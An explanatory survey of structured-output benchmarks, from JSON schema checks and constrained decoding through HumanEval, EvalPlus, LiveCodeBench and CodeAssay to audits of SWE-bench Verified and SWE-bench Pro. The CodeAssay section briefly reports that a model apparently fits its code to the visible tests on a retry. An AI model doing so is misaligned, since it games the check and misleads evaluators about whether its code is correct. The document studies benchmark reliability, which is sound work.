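# Structured-output benchmarks for language models: code, SQL, tables and JSON compared

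## What structured output is and how a program can mark it

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Structured output is a reply that another program has to be able to read: source code, a database query, a table, or data in a format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls it the default interface between language models and software, because models use a fixed format to call tools and fill in forms.

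Structured output is convenient to test because a program can check it. A structured-output benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each of which asks the model for one piece of such output, called the artifact. A program called the validator decides whether the artifact passes. Nobody has to read the replies, so researchers can mark thousands of them by the same standard. What a pass shows depends on what the validator checks, which varies a good deal between benchmarks.

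### One invoice, turned into JSON

When a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, a clerk can read it, but the accounting software cannot use it. The European Commission, which promotes electronic invoicing, explains that someone has to read paper, scanned and PDF invoices and type their data into the accounts system, whereas an invoice in a structured format goes straight in. If a supplier does not send a structured invoice, a language model can read the invoice in the clerk's place.

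Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, has a small example of this. The invoice has the number 12345 and the date 2024-01-15, and its customer is Acme Corp. It charges for two widgets at 150 dollars each and one setup fee of 200 dollars, 500 dollars in total. The developer lists the fields the software needs and the type of each, and a correct reply looks like this:

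```json
{
  "invoice_number": "12345",
  "date": "2024-01-15",
  "total_amount": 500.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "widget", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 150.00},
    {"description": "setup fee", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 200.00}
  ],
  "customer_name": "Acme Corp"
}
```

The sentence "Acme owes 500 dollars for two widgets and a setup fee" would work just as well for a human reader. But a program would have to search it for the amount, and the next reply might be worded differently. With the JSON version, the program looks up `total_amount` and gets a number it can add to other numbers.

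### Four kinds of artifact

**Code** is text in a programming language, such as Python, that a computer runs as instructions. The model receives a description of what the program should do ("add up the lines of an invoice") and must write a working function or a change to an existing program.

**An SQL query** is a request to a database, which stores data in tables. To find out how much a company has billed Acme Corp, a model might write `SELECT SUM(total_amount) FROM invoices WHERE customer_name = 'Acme Corp'`. The structured output is this query, which the database runs to calculate the total.

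**A table** arranges values in rows and columns, and a value's position determines its meaning. For example, 150.00 is the price of a widget because it is in the price column and the widget row. Models write tables as plain text, with commas or vertical bars between the cells. In a typical task, the model reads a passage of prose and puts the facts in it into a table.

**JSON** is a text format for data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out four simple types of value (strings, numbers, true/false and null) and two containers. An object is a set of named values in curly brackets, and an array is an ordered list in square brackets. Containers can be nested, as the line items are in the invoice. A single value at the end of a path, such as the unit price of the second line item, is a leaf value.

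### Four checks

A validator can make up to four checks. They have a natural order, since text that does not parse cannot run, and a query that does not run has no result to compare.

| Check | Code | SQL query | Table | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | syntax of the language | syntax of SQL | same number of cells in every row | JSON grammar |
| Does it fit the stated rules? | required function name and inputs | tables and columns that exist | required headings | fields, types and limits in a schema |
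| Does it run? | finishes without an error | database returns a result | nothing to run | nothing to run |
| Does it agree with a gold answer? | right outputs on test inputs | same result as the gold query | same cells | same leaf values |

A parser checks text against the grammar of its language and reports an error where the text breaks the rules. JSON's grammar is short and strict. Under the standard that Bray edited, a number may not begin with an extra leading zero and `true` must be in lower case. Parsing catches a missing bracket, a currency sign before an unquoted number, or a phrase such as "Here is your JSON" before the object. It does not check whether the content is what the task asked for, so `{"colour": "blue"}` parses even if the task was to produce an invoice. Two parsers can also give different results for the same text, because the standard permits a parser to accept forms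 that are not strictly JSON. When an object contains the same name twice, many parsers keep only the last value and others report an error.

The rules for JSON are usually written in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields, types and limits an object must have. A schema can also cap the length of an array or give a pattern that a string must match (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*). An output has schema compliance if it parses and satisfies every rule, even if its values are wrong. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while its Structured Outputs feature also ensures that the reply fits the developer's schema.

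The rule check catches an invoice that has no total, or that has the words "five hundred" where a number belongs. It cannot verify that 500 is the right number, or even that the invoice adds up. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the standard, describes validation as working without querying data elsewhere in the same document. A total of 5,000 therefore passes even when the line items add up to 500.

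A validator can check code and queries by running them, but not JSON or tables, which only hold data. It runs the program or sends the query to a database, normally with a time limit, and records any error. This exposes faults that are hard to find in the text alone, such as a division by zero or a loop that never ends. It misses code and queries that run without error but compute the wrong thing. If the query above had `'Acme'` in place of `'Acme Corp'`, the database would find no matching rows and return an empty total without reporting an error.

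**Agreement with a gold answer.** A gold answer is a reference answer that people wrote or checked. Of the four checks, only comparison with a gold answer can catch a wrong total in a well-formed invoice. The comparison needs a rule for what counts as the same. In Dusseault and colleagues' draft rule for JSON, the order of fields in an object makes no difference, and neither do trailing zeros, so 500 equals 500.00. Strings must match character for character and arrays item for item. A model therefore fails if it lists the setup fee before the widgets and the gold answer lists them the other way round, although the order doesn't affect the invoice's accuracy.

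The gold check can also give the wrong mark. If the person who wrote the gold answer misread the invoice, a model that reads it correctly loses the point. Tests for code cover only the inputs their author thought of. A wrong query can return the right result by luck, for instance when it leaves out the condition on the customer and Acme is the only customer in the test database.

### False passes, false fails and contamination

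A false pass is a wrong artifact that the validator accepts. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a JSON object with one field. The model returned `{"answer": "27"}`. The object parses and has the required shape, so a validator that stops at the rule check accepts it. But the correct answer is x = 14, and 27 is the value of 2x − 1.

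A false fail is a correct artifact that the validator rejects. If the gold answer is 0.5 and the model writes 1/2, a validator that compares the two as text marks the model wrong. Lee and colleagues had this problem with competition mathematics. Their program converted mathematical expressions to a common form before comparing them, but it still missed correct answers that were inside different markup, so they used a language model to mark those problems instead.

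Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A looser comparison accepts the correct answer 1/2, but sooner or later it also accepts a wrong one. Every benchmark score therefore depends on the validator as well as the model.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can make a score misleading even when the validator works perfectly. A model that has seen a solution may simply reproduce it, and the copy passes all four checks because they examine only the output, which is correct. The score is then not reliable evidence of how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind, where it has no solution to recall. Benchmarks whose tasks and answers are on the open web are the most exposed, because developers gather much of their training text there.

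### Constrained decoding

Developers can also use constrained decoding to prevent format errors as the model writes, rather than catch them afterwards. At each step of generation, this technique blocks every token that would break the required format. A token is a fixed string that a model reads or writes as a single unit. *XGrammar* (2024) points out that a token need not be a complete word or even a complete character.

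1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum.
2. The decoder works out which tokens can still lead to a valid output, given the text so far, and masks the others. Masking sets their probability to zero.
3. The decoder renormalises, which means that it divides each surviving probability by the sum of the survivors, so that they add up to 1 again. It draws the next token from these and returns to step 1.

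In symbols, let h be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, p(t | h) the model's own probability for token t, and m(t) the mask, which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. The new probability q is

**q(t | h) = p(t | h) · m(t) / α(h)**

where α(h) is the sum of p(a | h) over all permitted tokens a. Reddy and colleagues call α(h) the feasible mass: the share of its own probability that the model had placed on valid tokens.

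A toy model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has just written `"total_amount":` in the invoice. The schema requires a number next, so `USD` is invalid.

| Token | Score | p | Mask | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `USD` | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `500` | 1.39 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| `200` | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |

The valid tokens have a total probability of 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, and dividing by it doubles the probability of each. The mask prevents the model from breaking the format, which it would otherwise have done half the time. The token `200` is the price of the setup fee and the wrong total, but the mask allows it because it is a number, so its probability doubles along with that of the correct answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gets the same result by setting the scores of invalid tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

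The list of permitted tokens changes as the text grows. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, only `A` is ruled out. After the model writes `.2`, a second decimal point would be an error, so only `42` and `1` are permitted. For JSON, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes converting the developer's schema into a grammar in advance and consulting it after every token. Engines differ in how they do this and in how much of JSON Schema they support.

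Because the mask works one token at a time, it gives a different distribution of outputs from letting the model write freely and discarding invalid replies. Alpay and Senturk show this with a format that has just two valid outputs, `a` and `ba`. Their model starts with `b` 40 percent of the time but follows it with `a` only 1 percent of the time, so `ba` makes up about 6 percent of its valid free replies. Under the mask, both first letters are legal, so the model still starts with `b` 40 percent of the time. It must then write `a`, which raises the share of `ba` to 40 percent. Whether such shifts make real answers worse is a separate question.

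*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee that comes with masking to the decoding procedure, and excludes both termination and correct meaning. Anthropic lists exceptions for its own models: the model may refuse the request, the reply may hit the length limit before the last bracket, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters. Anthropic's version of masking also does not support minimum and maximum values, so most of its software libraries move these limits into the field's description, where the model can read them, and some then check the finished reply against the original schema. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested model providers' built-in structured-output modes on 2,761 extraction tasks, and GPT-5.6 met the schema in 98.8 percent of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3 percent.

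## HumanEval and its successors: short programs marked by unit tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to test Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the problems themselves for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* because GitHub already held solutions to many older exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest website Codeforces.

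Until then, researchers had mostly compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference solution. This works badly for code because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs with BLEU, a common measure of textual similarity, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped. They therefore ran each program against unit tests, each of which calls the function with a fixed input and checks the output. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

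### One task from prompt to verdict

One of the easier problems is to add 1 to every number in a list. Everything except the last line of this program is the prompt, and the model writes the last line:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    (two worked examples)
    """
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

1. The model receives the signature, which gives the function's name and inputs, and a description with examples of correct outputs.
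2. The model continues the text. Generation stops when it starts something outside the function, such as a second function or a print statement.
3. The validator joins the model's lines to the prompt and runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Generated code can be harmful as well as wrong, so Chen and colleagues' sandbox also has a firewall that blocks network connections.
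4. The tests call the finished function. One of them might check that `incr_list([3, 2, 1])` returns `[4, 3, 2]`. The program passes only if every test succeeds.

Codex passed this problem in about 90 percent of attempts. It passed in only about 0.5 percent of attempts on a harder problem, where it had to undo a function that rotates letters in groups of three.

### The pass@k formula

Because a model draws its tokens at random, it can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The metric pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers collect n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

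**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the selections of k attempts that contain only failures, and the denominator counts all selections of k attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking k attempts and finding no success among them. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1, the fraction of draws with no passing attempt is C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, it is C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 21/252, or about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues, who used 200 attempts per problem, show that this second method underestimates pass@k on average.

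With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. With 100 attempts Codex solved 70.2 percent, but that figure assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions produced at least one program that passed the tests in 100 attempts for 77.5 percent of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability, it passed for 44.5 percent. A user without tests also has to choose an attempt without knowing which ones are correct, so pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, is usually the more useful number.

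### Wrong programs that passed

A program can pass seven or eight tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval problem 58, which asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. It passed HumanEval's tests because the expected answers were short runs of small numbers, such as 2, 3, 4, which a set happens to give back in ascending order. It failed when Liu and colleagues ran it with `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists. The right answer is `[1, 6, 8]`, but in the standard version of Python a set of these numbers comes out as 8, 1, 6.

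Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find such errors in bulk. For each problem, it first gives ChatGPT the gold answer and has it generate about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then makes about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. It runs the gold answer and the model's program on every input and compares the outputs. Differences on inputs the function was never meant to handle would be meaningless, so they wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them. The new version, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

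The extra tests in HumanEval+ lowered the scores of nearly all 26 models. GPT-4 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent and ChatGPT from 73.2 to 63.4. The largest drop in pass@k was 28.9 percent of the original score. Some rankings changed too. WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and Phind-CodeLlama had trailed it, but both beat it on HumanEval+.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues picked a small subset, about 16 tests per problem, that still caught the incorrect programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0 percent on this subset and 76.2 percent on the full set.

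EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the gold answers, so those answers must be correct. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's gold answers, affecting 11 percent of the problems. In problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, the gold answer lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake, but the new tests would have wrongly failed every program that handled such dates correctly, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the gold answers.

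MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems that Google researchers released in the same year as HumanEval, also has flaws. It has only three tests per problem, and some of its crowdsourced problem descriptions were ambiguous, so the researchers later had to make a cleaned subset.

### BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench

EvalPlus kept the old problems and changed the tests, while BigCodeBench uses different problems. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained exercises, but BigCodeBench tasks require calls to libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or encrypting data. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports 1,140 tasks with 723 different function calls from 139 Python libraries, and *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 libraries per task. The model has to know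 what inputs each library function takes, what it returns, and how to combine the functions. One version of the benchmark has detailed technical descriptions, and another has short instructions closer to what a user would type.

BigCodeBench has even fewer tests per task than HumanEval, 5.6 on average, but *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) puts their branch coverage at about 99 percent. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches, such as the two sides of an `if`, that run during testing. High coverage means that the tests ran nearly all of the gold answer, but they could still miss a mistake in it.

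*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) deals with contamination, which better tests cannot fix. It scores a model only on problems from after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. The benchmark has 511 dated problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, with about 17 tests each. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode does not, so for LeetCode problems GPT-4 Turbo wrote small programs that generate suitable inputs. The benchmark leaves out problems with more than one right answer, because checking against a fixed list of expected outputs would fail some correct programs.

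They saw sharp drops on LeetCode problems from after August 2023 for a DeepSeek model, October 2023 for GPT-4o and January 2024 for Codestral. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*, a January 2026 survey by Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, puts the drop on problems from after the cut-off at 15 to 20 percent and attributes it to contamination. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since later contests are also harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two effects by also measuring the drop in models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data extends past the newest problem in the set. Those models have no special advantage on the older problems, so any drop in their scores comes from difficulty, and only a larger drop in another model is evidence of contamination.

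### Where the scores stand in 2026

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of work up to October 2026, classes HumanEval+, MBPP+ (the EvalPlus version of MBPP) and LiveCodeBench's latest release, v6, as legacy anchors, meaning that researchers run them only to compare new results with old ones. The newest scores come from *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August review of AI-assisted programming; *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models; and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a September paper that ran several models on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark of contest problems.

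| Benchmark | Newest score | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MBPP | 95% or more for the strongest models | *Vibe Coding*, August 2026 | legacy anchors |
| BigCodeBench | far below the human baseline of 97% | *Vibe Coding*, August 2026 | still has room at the top |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.52%, Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals AI, September 2026 | legacy anchor |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 78.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, September 2026 | no public set after September 2025 |

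*Vibe Coding* attributes most of the remaining errors on HumanEval and MBPP to faults in the datasets, so a model that gains another point there might only have matched a mistaken answer.

Vals AI has stopped running LiveCodeBench on new models because the scores have saturated, though models still struggle with the hardest third of difficulty levels. Contamination is now also a risk, because the newest problems in v6 are from April 2025 and a model whose training data ends later may have seen all 1,055 problems in the set. LiveCodeBench Pro has the same weakness, though its newest problems are slightly more recent. Kadam points out that testing a 2026 model on unseen problems now requires collecting them oneself from more recent contests.

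Kadam's own experiments suggest that an old benchmark can also distort comparisons between methods. He tested ten techniques for improving the quality of generated code, including asking the model to revise its code after reading a code checker's warnings. On the two strongest models, almost every technique lowered HumanEval+ scores, in one case by 9.94 points. On contest problems published after the models' training cut-offs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Much of the apparent harm was therefore specific to HumanEval+, which Kadam thinks is probably contaminated.

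### CodeAssay's audit of its own answer key

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, wrote a new benchmark of 185 Python tasks and audited it before scoring any models. A second author, who had not written the tasks, tried to break each gold answer and to write wrong programs that would pass the tests. The detailed records cover the first 138 tasks, and 87 of those had at least one defect:

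- In 7 tasks, the gold answer failed or contradicted the task's own tests.
- In 28 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description did not mention, so a correct reading of the task could still fail.
- In 59 tasks, the auditor found a wrong program that passed.

They dropped 3 tasks that they could not repair and fixed the rest. The number of assertions (individual checks inside the tests) in the remaining 135 tasks rose from 814 to 1,242.

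The researchers then ran both the old and the new tests on 1,890 programs that models had already written for these tasks. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9 percent, with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average correctness moved only from 91.0 to 91.2 percent. But the gap between the best and worst model doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. A benchmark can evidently have a stable average and still compare models poorly. The models had written these programs from the repaired descriptions, so the experiment measures the effect of the new tests separately from that of clearer instructions.

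CodeAssay also divides its tests into a public set, most of which the model sees, and a hidden set that decides the score. If the model's first program fails the public tests, the model gets the error messages and one more try. For GPT-4o mini, the second try turned four failures on the hidden tests into passes and three passes into failures, as one would expect if the model sometimes fits its code to the tests it can see. Final scores ranged from 77.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 98.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, so the top models are already close to the maximum score on this new benchmark.

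### Mutation testing

An auditor finds only the weaknesses they think of. Mutation testing measures a test suite more systematically. A program makes many copies of the gold answer, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, such as `>` changed to `>=`. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

A correct date checker, for example, rejects a day in January if `day > 31`. A mutant that changes this to `day >= 31` wrongly rejects 31 January. Only a test with a date on the 31st can expose the error, so if the mutant passes every test, the suite lacks such a test and its author can add one.

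Some mutants cannot be killed because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For example, a function that computes the absolute value of an integer might keep the number if it is at least 0 and flip its sign otherwise. If "at least 0" becomes "more than 0", the function also flips the sign of 0, which is still 0. Unless someone identifies and removes these equivalent mutants, the mutation score understates how good the tests are.

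Siddeeq and colleagues generated 4,008 mutants from their gold answers. The full test suites killed 82.6 percent of them, and the hidden tests alone killed 74.8 percent. Both figures are lower bounds because the researchers did not remove equivalent mutants. The full suites covered 97.0 percent of the branches in the gold answers but still missed up to about one planted error in six.

Estevam (2026), in *TEA-Bench-BR*, went further with a benchmark in which models turn written rules for autism screening into code. The hidden tests caught all 1,955 mutants that could behave differently from the gold answer. In the main experiment, every attempt by Gemma 4 31B ended with the visible tests passing, but 19.4 percent failed at least one hidden test. Estevam designed the mutants and the hidden tests around the same boundary cases, so despite the perfect mutation score, the tests may be weaker against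 other kinds of mistakes.

### Fast and slow programs

Ordinary unit tests check only the output, so a slow program passes as long as it finishes within the time limit. Some benchmarks therefore also measure speed by timing each correct program against a standard solution. Each task comes with a faster solution to show that improvement is possible. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked whether the tests could detect the speed difference between the two solutions. They ran each solution 30 times for 1,538 tasks from four such benchmarks, EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury.

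The supposedly faster solution was reliably faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11 percent. EvalPerf, which deliberately uses demanding tasks and inputs, had the highest share at 13.56 percent, and Mercury had the lowest at 4.3 percent. Timings vary from run to run even on the same machine, and EffiBench and Mercury had timed each program only once, so some of the differences they recorded were probably noise.

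Le and colleagues examined 308 of the tasks where they found no reliable difference. In 99 of these, the "faster" solution contained no real improvement, and in 15 of the 99 it was identical to the standard one. The other 209 had a better method, but the test inputs were too small to show it. One task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every group of three, while the faster one goes through pairs and looks up whether the third number it needs has already appeared. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million groups of three but only about half a million pairs. The longest list in the tests has 6 numbers, which makes only 20 groups, so both solutions finish almost instantly.

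Le and colleagues had two language models write more demanding tests, with larger inputs, for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no difference. The new tests revealed a reliable speed-up in 24 to 25 percent of those tasks. Speed is also hard to measure in whole software projects. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) re-ran the official solutions on four kinds of cloud machine, and only 39 of 102 tasks in one benchmark and 11 of 140 in another met the benchmark's own rules every time.

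## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro: changes to real software projects

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix a reported problem in an existing software project, rather than write a program from scratch as in the short-function benchmarks. The artifact is a patch, a set of edits to the project's files. The validator applies the patch and runs the project's own tests.

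### From a GitHub issue to a verdict

On GitHub, users of a project report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who wants to resolve an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. It often contains new tests as well as new code. Jimenez and colleagues collected issues that pull requests had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The code in each pull request serves as the gold answer, or gold patch, and the validator uses the tests.

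OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the gold patch is applied and pass afterward, so they check that the model has fixed the problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the model has not broken anything else.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

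1. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It does not see the pull request or the tests.
2. The model works as an agent, which means that it can open and edit files over many steps. Its edits form the patch.
3. The validator runs the FAIL_TO_PASS tests on the edited project. Here, the test calls `kernS` with the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1).
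4. The validator runs the PASS_TO_PASS tests.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its input. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 resolved 2.7 percent of tasks with one scaffold and 28.3 percent with another. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

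### How people screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified

In the SymPy task, the test checks exactly what the user complained about, but other tasks are less fair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with wording that contributors settled on while discussing the pull request, so a model that sees only the issue would have to guess it.

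OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find such tasks. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem.

This rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. Reviewers had marked 38.3 percent as too vague and 61.1 percent as having unfair tests, and many tasks had both problems. OpenAI built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hard tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

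GPT-4o resolved 33.2 percent of the new set with its best scaffold, compared with 16 percent of the original benchmark. The new set was easier on average, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the usual measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

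At least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI put most of the flawed tasks into two groups:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5 percent of the 138) insist on a detail of the original fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails with an import error.
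- **Wide tests** (18.8 percent) check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

The audit found 82 bad tasks, which is 59.4 percent of those it reviewed, so at least 16.4 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bad. The rate is higher among the reviewed tasks than in the whole benchmark because the audit selected tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Because o3 solved them consistently, their tests evidently accept at least some solutions, but they could still accept wrong ones.

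At least 82 tasks are flawed. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best result at the time.

Some models still passed flawed tasks, though, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the issue does not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. Such tests give an unfair advantage to models trained on the project's later history.

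To measure contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the solution and had 15 turns to draw out details, while another model rated how much each reply revealed. All three models reproduced material from some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.
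- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a description, produced the condition that the gold patch had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that the gold patch had deleted.

The Claude example is the weakest evidence because the comment was in the project's code before the fix, so a model could know it without having seen the patch. The probe shows only that models had seen some tasks. The effect on their scores is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but not how much more likely. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

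### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Its builders went through pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) and kept those where a fix or new feature made failing tests pass. The gold patches change an average of 107 lines across four files.

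SWE-bench Verified discards vague issues, whereas experts add information to them for SWE-bench Pro. These experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with the names of the functions that the tests will call, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint.

Scale AI also tried to limit contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Scale AI expects these licences to discourage developers from training on the code. It holds back another 858 tasks, and 276 more come from the private code of 18 startups. GPT-5 resolved 23.1 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the private ones. Scale Labs considers the private set a more realistic test of how well a model generalises. But the two sets also come from different projects,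 so the gap alone does not prove contamination.

The February probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and no model could recite a complete gold patch.

### The audit of July 2026

The top score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each of these several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

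The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent. These are shares of the whole set, so the comparable figure for the older benchmark is 16.4 percent, not the 59.4 percent from February. SWE-bench Pro therefore seems to have a larger share of broken tasks than the benchmark it was meant to replace. The comparison is rough because the two audits selected suspect tasks differently, and nobody reviewed the remaining tasks in either set.

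| Flaw | Example | Wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | pylint tests import `get_annotation`, a name the issue never gives | false fail |
| Underspecified prompt | SymPy tests cover three faults, but the prompt describes one | false fail |
| Low-coverage tests | NodeBB, a forum program, should let people register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | false pass |
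| Misleading prompt | Open Library prompt shows one space at the start of an entry, but the tests require two | false fail |

The first two examples come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI called the same flaws narrow and wide tests. The NodeBB example is from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation in February. It reports an audit of 100 random tasks, many of which had tests that barely checked the required feature. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require a wrong answer. The project had once implemented "is not one of" as "is one of", and the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix.

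The engineers named low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the public tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1 percent, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Low coverage is hard to notice because it lets wrong patches pass, leaving no failure to investigate.

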